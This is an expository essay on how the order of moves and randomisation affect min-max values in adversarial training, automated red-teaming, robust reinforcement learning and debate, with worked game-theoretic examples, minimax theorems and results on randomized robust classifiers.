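# When the order of moves matters in adversarial training and red-teaming games

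## What does it mean to move first?

Adversarial training, automated red-teaming, robust reinforcement learning and debate are methods for making AI systems safer or more reliable, and researchers describe them all as contests between two sides. In adversarial training, engineers train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) on inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. Automated red-teaming uses one language model to write prompts that draw harmful answers from another. Robust reinforcement learning trains an agent to act well in the worst environment within a given range. In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a judge.

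In each game, one side tries to lower a single number and the other tries to raise it. That number can depend on which side commits first and what the other side knows when it responds. A claim that a model is safe "in the worst case" is therefore incomplete without the order of moves. The terms for describing that order come from game theory.

### Two filters and two attacks

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player makes a choice, and the two choices determine one number. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) defines that number as one player's loss and the other's gain. The *defender* tries to make it small, and the *attacker* tries to make it large. The defender can be a classifier, a language model, or whoever chooses one.

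Suppose a defender must screen messages with filter A or filter B, and an attacker can send attack a or attack b. The loss is the share of harmful messages that get through.

| | Attack a | Attack b | Largest loss in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filter B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Smallest loss in the column | 0.1 | 0.2 | |

Suppose the defender has to commit first and the attacker sees the choice. If the defender picks filter A, the attacker sends b and the loss is 0.8. If the defender picks filter B, the attacker sends a and the loss is 0.6. Each reply is a *best response*, the move that does best against a given choice by the other player. The defender can foresee both replies, so it picks B and loses 0.6. This is the *min-max value*, the loss when the defender commits first and the attacker replies knowing that choice.

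If the attacker commits first and chooses a, the defender answers with A and loses 0.1. If the attacker chooses b, the defender answers with B and loses 0.2. The attacker prefers b, so the *max-min value* is 0.2. Subtracting this from the min-max value gives the *duality gap*, here 0.4. When the gap is zero, the order of commitment does not matter.

Going first never helps in a game of this kind, and the proof is short. Write L(x, y) for the loss when the defender chooses row x and the attacker chooses column y. For every x and every y,

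smallest loss in column y ≤ L(x, y) ≤ largest loss in row x.

The left-hand side depends only on the column and the right-hand side only on the row, so the inequality holds for any column paired with any row. In particular, it holds for the column whose smallest loss is greatest and the row whose largest loss is least. The smallest loss in that column is the max-min value, and the largest loss in that row is the min-max value, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value.

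The argument holds only if every row can be paired with every column, so that neither player's choice removes any of the other's options. Suppose the rules forbid the pair (B, b), and whoever moves second must complete a permitted pair. A defender who moves first picks B, which leaves the attacker only a, and loses 0.6. If the attacker moves first, they pick b, the defender is left with only A, and the loss is 0.8. The max-min value (0.8) is now larger than the min-max value (0.6), so both sides want to go first.

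### Two kinds of equilibrium

When the defender leads, the filter game ends at (B, a). This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits to the choice that is best for it given how the follower will respond, and the follower sees that commitment and makes its best response. It is not a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the attacker kept playing a, the defender could cut its loss from 0.6 to 0.1 by switching to filter A. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) describes an outcome in a sensor-placement game that is also not a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker is already making its best response but the defender would gain by switching to the other placement.

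No pair in the filter table is a Nash equilibrium. The attacker would switch from (A, a) to b, the defender from (A, b) to B, the attacker from (B, b) to a, and the defender from (B, a) back to A. No pair can be an equilibrium when the gap is positive. If one were, with loss v, the defender could announce its choice first and lose at most v, so the min-max value would be at most v. The attacker could likewise announce its choice first and secure at least v, so the max-min value would be at least v. Since the max-min value cannot exceed the min-max value, both would equal v and the gap would be zero.

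Jin and colleagues give an example of a game with a smooth loss but no such equilibrium. The loss is sin(x + y), where the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y. Whoever moves second can set the sum to any value, so the loss is 1 when the attacker moves second and −1 when the defender does. By contrast, Jin and colleagues show that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists whenever the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets.

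They also insist that adversarial training is a defender-first game in its standard form, since one player picks a classifier and the other then picks noise to undermine it. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, set out the pieces. The rows of the table become a *hypothesis class*, the set of classifiers from which the defender may choose, for instance all neural networks of a certain width and depth. The columns become rules for altering inputs, each by no more than a set amount ε. The largest loss in a classifier's row is its *adversarial risk*, the expected error when an attacker may change each input, within the limit, to cause a mistake:

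adversarial risk of C = average over inputs z with label t of [ the largest loss of C(z′) against t, over all z′ within ε of z ].

The maximum is inside the average because the attacker tailors its change to each input as well as to the classifier. The min-max value is the smallest adversarial risk in the hypothesis class. Adversarial risk can be much higher than ordinary error. Gao and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and it labelled 72.2% of the unaltered images correctly. When the attacker could shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the network labelled 40.1% correctly. Its ordinary error was therefore about 0.28 and its adversarial risk about 0.60.

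### Leaving the choice to chance

So far both players have used *pure strategies*, which are single fixed choices. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over choices. Suppose the defender uses filter A with probability p and filter B otherwise. Its expected loss is 0.6 − 0.5p against attack a and 0.2 + 0.6p against attack b. Raising p helps against a and hurts against b, so the defender does best where the two lines cross, at p = 4/11. Both attacks then give an expected loss of 23/55, about 0.418.

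The attacker can also randomise. If it sends a with probability q, the expected loss is 0.8 − 0.7q under filter A and 0.2 + 0.4q under filter B. These are equal at q = 6/11, where the loss is again about 0.418. The expected loss is now the same whichever player moves first, and the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. Minimax theorems give the general conditions under which this happens. Randomising helps whichever player has to go first. It lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0.418 when the defender goes first and raises it from 0.2 to 0.418 when the attacker does.

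Gao and colleagues prove that when an attacker alters a finite set of inputs to a neural network, the mixed value always lies between the two pure values. They also give a small game in which all three values differ. One version of it has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), once 1 is added to every entry so that no loss is negative. The defender loses 1 if it must commit first to a pure strategy, 0.5 if the attacker must, and about 0.67 if both may mix.

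### What the attacker sees

The order of moves depends on what each player knows when it chooses, not on when it acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. If neither firm learns of the other's plan before settling its own, the game is simultaneous, even if one commits months earlier. Similarly, an attack on an AI system is *oblivious* if the attacker settles on it without knowing the defence, and *adaptive* if the attacker designs it after seeing the defence. An attack written a year after a filter's release is still oblivious if the attacker never looked at the filter.

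Once the defender randomises, "seeing the defence" could mean seeing the odds, which are the probabilities with which the defender picks each filter, or seeing the draw, which is the filter actually picked, before attacking. An attacker might also see nothing. The table gives the expected loss for four defenders. The attacker who sees nothing plays its own 6/11 mixture, and the others respond optimally to what they see.

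| Defender's strategy | Attacker sees nothing | Attacker sees the odds | Attacker sees the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.418 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always B | 0.418 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A or B with equal chance | 0.418 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A with probability 4/11 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.673 |

Seeing the odds gives an opponent no advantage against the 4/11 mixture, but it does against any other strategy. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent gets against it. It is 0.382 for always choosing A, 0.182 for always choosing B, 0.082 for the even coin and zero for the 4/11 mixture. Usage varies, and the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures exploitability by what it calls the "duality gap" of a policy. In this sense, a badly chosen policy has a large gap even in a game where the order of moves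 makes no difference.

Randomising doesn't help against an attacker who sees the draw. If A comes up the attacker sends b, and if B comes up it sends a, so the expected loss is 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p), or 0.6 + 0.2p. This is lowest when p is zero, so the defender should run filter B every time, and the value returns to 0.6, as it was without mixed strategies. Randomising can still help if the draw leaks only some of the time. Suppose the attacker always knows the odds and sees the draw with probability r. The 4/11 mixture then gives an expected loss of about 0.418 + 0.255r, which stays below 0.6 until r reaches 5/7. Past that point the defender should run B every time.

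Researchers who study security games, in which a defender spreads patrols or inspections over possible targets, have asked how much a real attacker sees. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) gives the usual reason for assuming that the attacker knows the odds, which is that surveillance reveals how often patrols take each route, but adds that many attackers do little surveillance. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) models this uncertainty with an attacker who observes the defender's mixed strategy with some probability. In the filter game, this probability would not matter to a defender who plays the 4/11 mixture, because 0.418 holds whether or not the attacker observes the mixture.

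The order of moves can matter when the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites, and moving first may even be an advantage. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* proves that, in its sensor games, a defender who openly commits to the best mixed strategy does at least as well as in simultaneous play.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a language-model example of an attacker who sees the draw. A Leader model writes a response to a prompt, and a Follower model reads that response before writing a rival one. The Follower's objective is to make an ensemble of preference models (programs that predict which of two responses people would prefer) disagree about the pair, and the Leader's is to keep the disagreement small. Because the Follower reads the Leader's actual response, unpredictability doesn't protect the Leader. The Leader stays random only because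 a penalty keeps it close to a reference model.

### Committing to a policy and taking a turn

Within a conversation, a chatbot moves second, because it answers after reading the prompt. In another sense the defender moved first, because the developer released the chatbot before the attacker wrote the prompt. The developer committed to a strategy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a predetermined "program of play", meaning a rule that covers whatever the other player might do. The chatbot applies that rule each time it takes a turn.

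If the defender in the filter game can inspect each attack before choosing a filter, it has four pure strategies: always A, always B, A against a and B against b, or the reverse. Suppose it announces "A against a, B against b" and the attacker sees this policy before choosing an attack. The loss is 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the attack. The defender commits to its policy first, but its loss is still no more than the max-min value because it picks the filter after seeing the attack. This requires the defender to tell the attacks apart. If it can't, it has only the two constant rules, and without randomizing its loss is 0.6 again. A real model falls somewhere in between, because its hypothesis class contains some of the rules its developer would like but not others.

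Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train an attacking and a defending language model against each other in *MAGIC*. They define red-teaming as a game in which the attacker selects a prompt and the defender then replies. The defender's strategy is a distribution over replies for each possible prompt, and in equilibrium it must be a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They criticise earlier work for modelling the exchange as symmetric and ignoring its order. Cai and colleagues, by contrast, classify attacker–defender training as "synchronous interaction", where both sides act within the same round. The two accounts are compatible because Cai and colleagues sort methods by how the players update their strategies, while Wen and colleagues describe who speaks first in an exchange.

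In adversarial training, the defender commits to a classifier and the attacker replies with altered inputs. The classifier labels these inputs last, but by a rule the attacker already knows. In red-teaming of a released model, the developer commits to the model and the attacker replies with a way of writing prompts, although in each conversation the prompt comes before the answer. In robust reinforcement learning, the defender commits to a policy and an adversary, often called "nature", replies with the environment behaviour that is worst for that policy, though the two may alternate actions within an episode. Debate fits this scheme less well because the two debaters usually learn by playing against each other, so neither commits to a policy first. If the loss is the judge's chance of ending on the wrong answer, the defender is the debater who argues for the right one. Within a single debate,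 the two may speak in turn or at the same time.

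## When can the minimum and maximum be swapped?

The order of commitment mattered in the filter game when both sides used pure strategies, but not when both could randomise. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the min-max and max-min values are equal, so the duality gap is zero.

### Three theorems

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928, for games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. Suppose the defender picks row i with probability pᵢ, the attacker picks column j with probability qⱼ, and the loss is Lᵢⱼ. Then

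min over p of max over q of Σ pᵢqⱼLᵢⱼ = max over q of min over p of Σ pᵢqⱼLᵢⱼ.

Holzman (2023) explains in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* that, on each side of the equation, one player announces a mixed strategy and the other replies knowing the probabilities but not which move was drawn. In every finite game, the minimum and maximum can therefore be swapped without changing the value, provided the first player's draw stays secret.

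Von Neumann also proved a more general version, in which the defender chooses a point x from a set X and the attacker a point y from a set Y. If the loss L(x, y) is continuous, then

min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y)

whenever X and Y are convex and compact and L is convex in x and concave in y. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, it is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. The loss is convex in x if blending two choices never does worse than the same blend of their losses:

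L(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, y) ≤ λL(x₁, y) + (1 − λ)L(x₂, y), for λ between 0 and 1.

Concavity in y is the same inequality reversed.

If the loss is convex in the defender's choice x, the defender doesn't need to randomise. Instead of drawing x at random, it can play the average of the draws, and its loss will be no higher than the expected loss from randomising, whatever the attacker does. Similarly, the attacker doesn't need to randomise if the loss is concave in its choice. Compactness of the choice sets means that neither player can keep improving forever without reaching a best choice.

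Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, weakened these conditions. The loss need only be quasi-convex in x, which means that for any level c the choices with a loss of at most c form a convex set. It need only be quasi-concave in y, so that the attacks causing a loss of at least c form a convex set. Only one of X and Y has to be compact. Semicontinuity replaces continuity: if a series of attacks closes in on some attack y, and each causes a loss of at least c, then y itself must cause a loss of at least c. The matching condition on the defender's side is that a limit of choices with losses of at most c must also have a loss of at most c. Under these conditions

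inf over x of sup over y of L(x, y) = sup over y of inf over x of L(x, y),

where inf and sup stand for the lowest and highest levels that a player can approach, whether or not any single choice attains them.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, dropped convexity and concavity altogether and let the players randomise over infinite sets. If X and Y are compact and L is continuous, then

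min over μ of max over ν of E[L(x, y)] = max over ν of min over μ of E[L(x, y)],

where μ and ν are probability distributions over X and Y. (His proof also requires the sets to be Hausdorff, a technical property that all ordinary sets of numbers and vectors have.) Randomising helps because an expected loss is linear in each player's distribution, and a linear function is both convex and concave. A separate RAND Corporation paper, *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs*, extends the result to semicontinuous losses on compact metric spaces.

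### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Each game in this table breaks one of the conditions. The two columns on the right give the values when both players may randomise.

| Game | What fails | Max-min, pure | Min-max, pure | Max-min, mixed | Min-max, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x − y)² on the unit square | Concavity in y | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sion's step game | Semicontinuity in y | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
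| Sion–Wolfe game | Continuity, even with mixing | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/7 |
| Larger number game | Compactness, even with mixing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The order of moves can matter when the loss is not concave in the attacker's choice. In one example, the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². If the attacker goes first, the defender copies its number and the loss is 0. If the defender goes first, the attacker picks whichever of 0 and 1 is farther from x, so the defender's best choice is x = 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. The theorem requires the loss to be convex in x and concave in y, but this loss is convex in both. The attacker's good options are at opposite ends and everything between them is worse, so it has to randomize to close the gap. If it plays 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected loss is (x² + (1 − x)²)/2, which is never below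 1/4. The defender can still hold the loss to 1/4 by playing the fixed number x = 1/2.

With the loss 1 − (x − y)², which is concave in both choices, the roles are reversed and the attacker wants to match the defender. The pure min-max value is 1 and the pure max-min value is 3/4. The defender can lower its expected loss to 3/4 by playing 0 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can guarantee 3/4 without randomizing, by choosing y = 1/2.

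**Semicontinuity.** In Sion's example, the loss is 0 if x = 0 and y is below 1/2, or if x = 1 and y is at least 1/2. Otherwise it is 1. A defender who sees y before choosing x can always get a loss of 0, but if the defender commits first, the attacker can always cause a loss of 1. This gap exists even though the sets are compact and the loss is quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y. Semicontinuity fails only at x = 1, y = 1/2, where the loss is 0 even though attacks just below 1/2 cause a loss of 1. If the loss at that point were 1, as semicontinuity requires, then y = 1/2 would cause a loss of 1 against every x, and the loss would be 1 whoever moved first.

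**Continuity under mixing.** Randomising allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped in that game, but not in the one that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957. In their game, the defender chooses d and the attacker chooses a, both between 0 and 1. The loss is −1 if a < d < a + 1/2, 0 if d = a or d = a + 1/2, and +1 otherwise.

Suppose the attacker commits first to a mixed strategy. If it puts at most 1/3 of its probability below 1/2, the defender plays d = 1. The loss is then +1 only when a is below 1/2, so the expected loss is at most 1/3. If the attacker puts more than 1/3 below 1/2, the defender plays a number just under 1/2, close enough that at least 1/3 of the attacker's probability still lies below it. The defender gains 1 on that third and loses at most 1 on the rest, so the expected loss is at most 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The attacker can reach this bound by playing 0, 1/2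 and 1 with equal probability.

Now suppose the defender commits first.

- If it puts at least 3/7 of its probability below 1, the attacker plays a = 1 and the expected loss is at least 3/7.
- Otherwise more than 4/7 sits on d = 1. If at most 1/7 lies strictly between 0 and 1/2, the attacker plays a = 0 and gets at least 4/7 − 1/7 = 3/7.
- If more than 1/7 lies there, the attacker plays just under 1/2 and keeps at least 1/7 below its own number. It wins on that 1/7 and on the 4/7 at d = 1, and it can lose on no more than 2/7, which leaves at least 3/7.

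The defender can keep the loss to at most 3/7 by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The gap is therefore 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, or about 0.095, even though both players can randomise. The player who moves second can get closer to 1/2 from below than the player who moves first.

Small changes to the game can remove this gap. Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, change the loss from one to zero at the single point a = 1, d = 0, and both values become 1/3. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* reports that replacing the 1/2 in the rule with a slightly larger number gives a value of 1/3, and a slightly smaller number gives 1/2. It also restricts both players to evenly spaced grids. Each grid game has a value because it is finite, but that value is 2/5 when the number of steps is even and 3/7 when it is odd. With a small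 adjustment to the payoff, the value becomes 1/2, which is outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7. So when the loss has jumps, a zero gap in a discretised game is poor evidence about the original game.

**Compactness.** Suppose a filter reads the first k words of a message, and an attacker hides a harmful instruction at word n, with no limit on k or n. The attack succeeds if n is larger than k. This is a version of the larger number game. Whatever distribution the defender announces for k, the attacker can choose an n larger than almost every draw, so the min-max value is 1. By the same argument with the roles reversed, the max-min value is 0. If message length were capped, the defender could read the whole message, and both values would be 0.

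An infinite game can have a value without being compact. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, proved that a game in which every outcome is a win or a loss has a zero gap if there is a limit on the size of the triangular patterns in its payoff table, like those in the larger number game. Holzman later showed that a win-lose game and all the smaller games inside it have zero gaps exactly when none of them is a copy of the larger number game. For classifiers, the result of Hanneke and colleagues links the swap to learnability. If the hypothesis class has a finite Littlestone dimension (a measure of how many mistakes an opponent can force on someone learning from a stream of examples), the game of classifiers against labelled examples has a zero gap under mixing.

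**Independent choices.** All these theorems assume that neither player's choice limits the other's. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) gives an example without that independence. The defender picks x to minimize the loss x² + y + 1, and the attacker picks y to maximize it. Both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, with x + y ≤ 0. The loss is continuous, convex in x and concave in y. If the defender moves first, the attacker replies with y = −x, and the loss x² − x + 1 is smallest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4. If the attacker moves first, it plays y = 1, which leaves the defender only x = −1 and a loss of 3. The max-min value therefore exceeds the min-max value, so even the usual inequality, max-min ≤ min-max, fails, as it did when a rule forbade one pair of moves in the filter game.

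Goktas and Greenwald conclude that problems in which one player's move limits the other's options are best treated as Stackelberg games. Simultaneous play makes little sense because each player would have to respect a limit set by a move it hasn't seen. A developer who caps prompt length is playing such a game, since the cap removes some of the attacker's options.

### When a policy can answer each attack separately

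There is a way to make the order of commitment irrelevant without convexity or randomness. Let the defender commit first, but to a policy p that gives an answer p(y) to each attack y. If the defender may fill in each answer separately, then

min over p of max over y of L(p(y), y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y).

To prove it, let p* answer every attack with the best reply to that attack. Its loss on y is then min over x of L(x, y), and its worst loss over all attacks is the right-hand side. No other policy can do better, because every policy loses at least min over x of L(x, y) on each y. In terms of the defender's reward r(y, a) for answering attack y with action a, the identity reads

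min over y of max over a of r(y, a) = max over p of min over y of r(y, p(y)).

In the filter game p* is the policy "A against a, B against b", whose worst loss equals the max-min value of 0.2.

The same reasoning works for averages. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) states the condition under which minimising an average loss over policies equals averaging the smallest losses at each input. The set of policies must be "decomposable", meaning that replacing a permitted policy's answers on some of the inputs with any other bounded answers always gives another permitted policy. *Minimization Interchange Theorem on Posets* (Chancelier, De Lara and Tran, 2021) extends the exchange beyond averages to other order-preserving measures. The identity also applies to an attacker that can tailor its change to each input, as in adversarial risk. An attacker that had to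 apply one change to every image would generally do less damage. Robust reinforcement learning has a similar condition, called rectangularity, which requires that nature can choose separately in each state.

A neural network breaks the condition because the same weights produce all of its answers. Suppose there are three prompts, numbered 0, 1 and 2, whose correct answers are 0, 1 and 0, and the loss is the distance from the correct answer. A lookup table has a worst loss of zero. A policy with two shared weights, p(y) = wy + b, can't get its worst loss below 1/2. Its answer to prompt 1 is always the average of its answers to prompts 0 and 2, so if those two are both below 1/2, its answer to prompt 1 is too, which makes the loss there more than 1/2. The policy p(y) = 1/2 has a worst loss of exactly 1/2. A larger network can come closer to a lookup table, but only if training can change its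 answer to one attack without making its answers to others worse.

Hidden information also prevents the swap, however flexible the model is. Suppose a student and a poisoner send a chatbot the same chemistry question. Answering gives a loss of 0 with the student and 1 with the poisoner, while refusing gives a loss of 0.5 with the student and 0 with the poisoner. If the chatbot could tell who was asking, it could always achieve a loss of 0. If it sees only the text, it must treat both users alike, and its best fixed rule is to refuse, with a worst-case loss of 0.5. Answering at random with probability 1/3 lowers the expected loss to 1/3 with either user, which is still above 0.

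### What changes with neural networks

When the policy is a network, the defender chooses its weights, and the loss is rarely convex in those weights. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes w₁w₂z from an input z, and the correct output is z. If the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)², the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (0, 0) has a loss of 1. The set of weights with a loss of at most 1/2 is therefore not convex, so even Sion's weaker condition fails.

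The attacker's side fails as well. Suppose the attacker can shift an input by any δ between −ε and ε, and the network's loss rises with |δ|. The best attacks are δ = −ε and δ = ε, but their midpoint, δ = 0, leaves the input unchanged. The (x − y)² game has the same structure.

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, list two reasons why Sion's theorem does not cover a standard game between two networks. The weights are unbounded, which is easy to fix, and the loss is not convex-concave, which is a consequence of using networks. Without these conditions, the theorems no longer guarantee that the minimum and maximum can be swapped, though a particular game may still have no gap because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

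The minimum and maximum can be swapped if both players can randomize their choices and the conditions of Glicksberg's theorem hold. They hold when a developer bounds the weights, trains on a finite set of inputs with a limit on each change, and uses a continuous loss. For example, suppose the loss is sin(x + y), where the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y, both from 0 to 2π. Without randomizing, the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is −1. If the defender picks 0 or π with equal probability, the expected loss is zero against every y. The attacker can guarantee zero in the same way, so the two values become equal.

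The cost falls on whoever has to run the mixture. The defender must keep many networks and draw one afresh for each attack, and the attacker must not see the draw. The guarantee also covers only the average. In the filter game the defender expects to lose 0.418, but it still loses 0.8 whenever filter A meets attack b. Gidel and colleagues consider distributions over network weights impractical. For games whose loss is linear in each side's model, they bound the number of networks needed to get within ε of the value by

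(4D²m/ε²) × ln(4ΛB√m/ε),

where m is the number of weights in the opponent's network, B bounds their size, D is the most that a player can change the loss by switching networks, and Λ limits how sharply the loss responds to the weights. With D = Λ = B = 1, an opponent with 100 weights and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 240,000 networks. It is only an upper limit, and the true number may be far smaller. In some games a single network is enough.

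### Can one pair of networks replace a mixture?

Gidel and colleagues start by observing that a game can be badly behaved in the weights but well behaved in what the networks compute. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, so averaging their outputs preserves that function, but averaging their weights destroys it. The theorem applies to games whose loss depends on the weights only through the two models and is linear in each model separately. Here, a model is either a function or a probability distribution that a network generates.

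The proof has three steps. First, the game has a value if each player may use averages of functions or mixtures of distributions. Second, a finite number of networks, drawn at random from the ideal mixture, comes close to that value. Third, one larger network can replace them all. For functions, the larger network places K networks side by side, scales each one's last layer by its share, and adds the outputs, so it has K times as many weights. For distributions, each small network turns a random number between 0 and 1 into an output. The large network divides that interval into K pieces and runs a different small network on each.

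The theorem gives both players networks with n weights, each no larger than R in size. Write θ for the defender's weights and w for the attacker's. For any ε > 0 there is a pair (θ*, w*) such that

max over small w of L(θ*, w) ≤ min over small θ of L(θ, w*) + ε + 2M/R,

where M limits how fast the loss changes with the models. "Small" networks have at least Cε√(n / log(R√n/ε)) weights, where C is a constant. In words, neither player can gain much by switching, so long as the alternatives are small networks.

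The formula guarantees protection only against very small networks. If n is 100 million, ε = 0.01, R = 100 and, for illustration, C = 1, those networks can have only about 23 weights. Gidel and colleagues note that the bound guarantees nothing when ε√n is below 1, which at this ε means fewer than 10,000 weights. They also require that the networks generating distributions use ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) and take a single random number as input. They think other units would work, but they leave open whether the result extends to several random numbers.

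Their experiment went beyond that last condition. In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide equal armies among battlefields without seeing each other's plan, and each tries to win as many fields as possible. The researchers trained one pair of small networks, each given 16 random numbers as input, to play a smoothed version with three battlefields. They then drew 5,000 plans from a trained network and searched for the best reply to them. Over 40 runs, the best reply's advantage shrank as training went on. A single network had learned to randomise well, though the game is much simpler than defending an image classifier or a chatbot.

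The theorem doesn't apply directly to adversarial training, because the usual training losses are not linear in the classifier's output and the attacker searches directly for a harmful change instead of picking a small network to generate one. Gidel and colleagues defend the limit on opponents by pointing to games such as StarCraft, where they want an agent to face humanlike strategies rather than finely tuned inputs that break its vision system. In adversarial training, those inputs are the threat. Gidel and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, treat adversarial training as a game in which the defender commits first. The defender therefore needs a bound on the min-max value, and a nearly balanced pair of networks gives one only against attackers as limited as the theorem assumes.

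## Does a robust classifier have to be random?

Randomising over classifiers can make it irrelevant who commits first, but a single fixed classifier would be simpler to run than a mixture. Whether it can do as well depends mostly on which classifiers the defender may choose from and how many categories the data has. Papers that differ on these points have reached conclusions that look contradictory. In all of them, the attacker may know the classifiers in the mixture and their probabilities, but not which one is drawn.

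### Three points on a line

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) begins with an example small enough to solve by hand. Half of the data is negative and sits at position 0. The other half is positive and split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker may move each point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, f1 and f2. The first labels points left of −1/2 positive and all others negative, while the second labels points right of 1/2 positive and all others negative. Each mislabels a quarter of the unaltered data.

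The attacker can move both positive points to 0, where f1 and f2 both output "negative", so the defender misclassifies that half of the data whichever one it uses. The attacker can also move the negative point to −1, where f1 misclassifies it, or to 1, where f2 does, but no single move causes both to misclassify it.

| | Negative point moves left | Negative point moves right | Largest loss in the row |
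|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| f2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "negative" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With only the first two rows, a defender who commits first to f1 or f2 loses 1. If the attacker commits first to a direction, the defender picks the classifier it doesn't fool and loses 1/2. If both can randomize, each does best by choosing either option with probability 1/2, and the expected loss is 3/4 whoever goes first. The duality gap is therefore 1/2 without randomization and zero with it.

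The classifier in the third row answers "negative" everywhere, so it gets the negative half right and the positive half wrong whatever the attacker does. If it is added to the defender's hypothesis class, a pure defender who goes first loses only 1/2, the same as when the attacker goes first, and the gap is zero. No other classifier, random or not, could do better, because the attacker can move all the data to 0, where half of it is positive and half negative, and any answer is wrong half the time. The defender needed to randomize only because its hypothesis class lacked this third classifier, which is simpler than the other two.

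### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue for randomising the classifier. For data with two classes, they prove that no Nash equilibrium exists when the classifier and the attacker are both deterministic, and that for every deterministic classifier some randomised one does better. Both results assume that the attacker incurs a penalty, equal to a fixed weight times either the share of inputs it alters or the average distance it moves them.

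If the attacker faces no penalty for moving points, an equilibrium can exist, though Pinot and colleagues call it trivial. Suppose the two classes form two bell curves on a line, with the decision boundary midway between them. The attacker pushes every point towards the boundary as far as the limit allows. Both curves shift inwards by the same amount, so the best boundary stays where it was and neither side has a reason to change. Many of these moves achieve nothing, so an attacker who faced a penalty for them would not make them.

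Suppose the defender in the three-point example can use any classifier, and a penalty for the attacker, 0.1 times the share of data it moves, is subtracted from the defender's loss. Against "always negative", the attacker gains nothing by moving points, so it leaves them alone. The defender would then prefer a classifier that gets all three unaltered points right by answering "positive" beyond 1/2 in either direction. Against this classifier, the attacker moves every point and the loss is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the defender goes back to "always negative". No deterministic classifier ends this cycle, and none has a loss below 0.5.

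A random defender can do slightly better. Suppose it answers "negative" everywhere with probability 0.9 and uses the other classifier with probability 0.1. Moving the negative point now succeeds with probability 0.1, which only just covers the cost. Each positive point contributes 0.9 times its weight, because the defender gets it wrong with probability 0.9 if it stays put, and with certainty, less the cost of 0.1, if it moves to 0. The total loss is 0.45. With a cost of 0.01 the same reasoning gives 0.495, so the benefit of randomising shrinks to nothing along with the cost. (The theorems of Pinot and colleagues assume that inputs of either class can occur anywhere, so the three points illustrate their argument without being a case of it.)

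Meunier and colleagues drop the cost and let both sides randomise. They prove that the duality gap is then zero for any hypothesis class if the loss is bounded and satisfies a semicontinuity condition in the input, like the one in Sion's theorem. A plain count of errors meets both conditions if the classifiers are neural networks with continuous activation functions and a tie counts as an error. In the proof, the attacker chooses an altered data distribution. The distributions it can reach without moving any point farther than ε form a convex and compact set, so a minimax theorem applies.

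Under this theorem, the defender can randomise but doesn't have to. With all three classifiers in the table, the gap is also zero, and the best "mixture" puts all its weight on "always negative". If the loss were convex, the defender wouldn't need to randomise either, as in von Neumann's theorem, but Meunier and colleagues cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for counting errors under attack.

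Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, keep two classes but remove the limits on the defender. A two-class classifier amounts to the region of input space it labels positive, and they allow practically any region, however jagged. They prove that in ordinary Euclidean space the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, made up of one fixed region and one altered distribution of data, so the defender doesn't need to randomise. The attacker may still have to split the data at one point between several destinations, which Meunier and colleagues would count as randomising.

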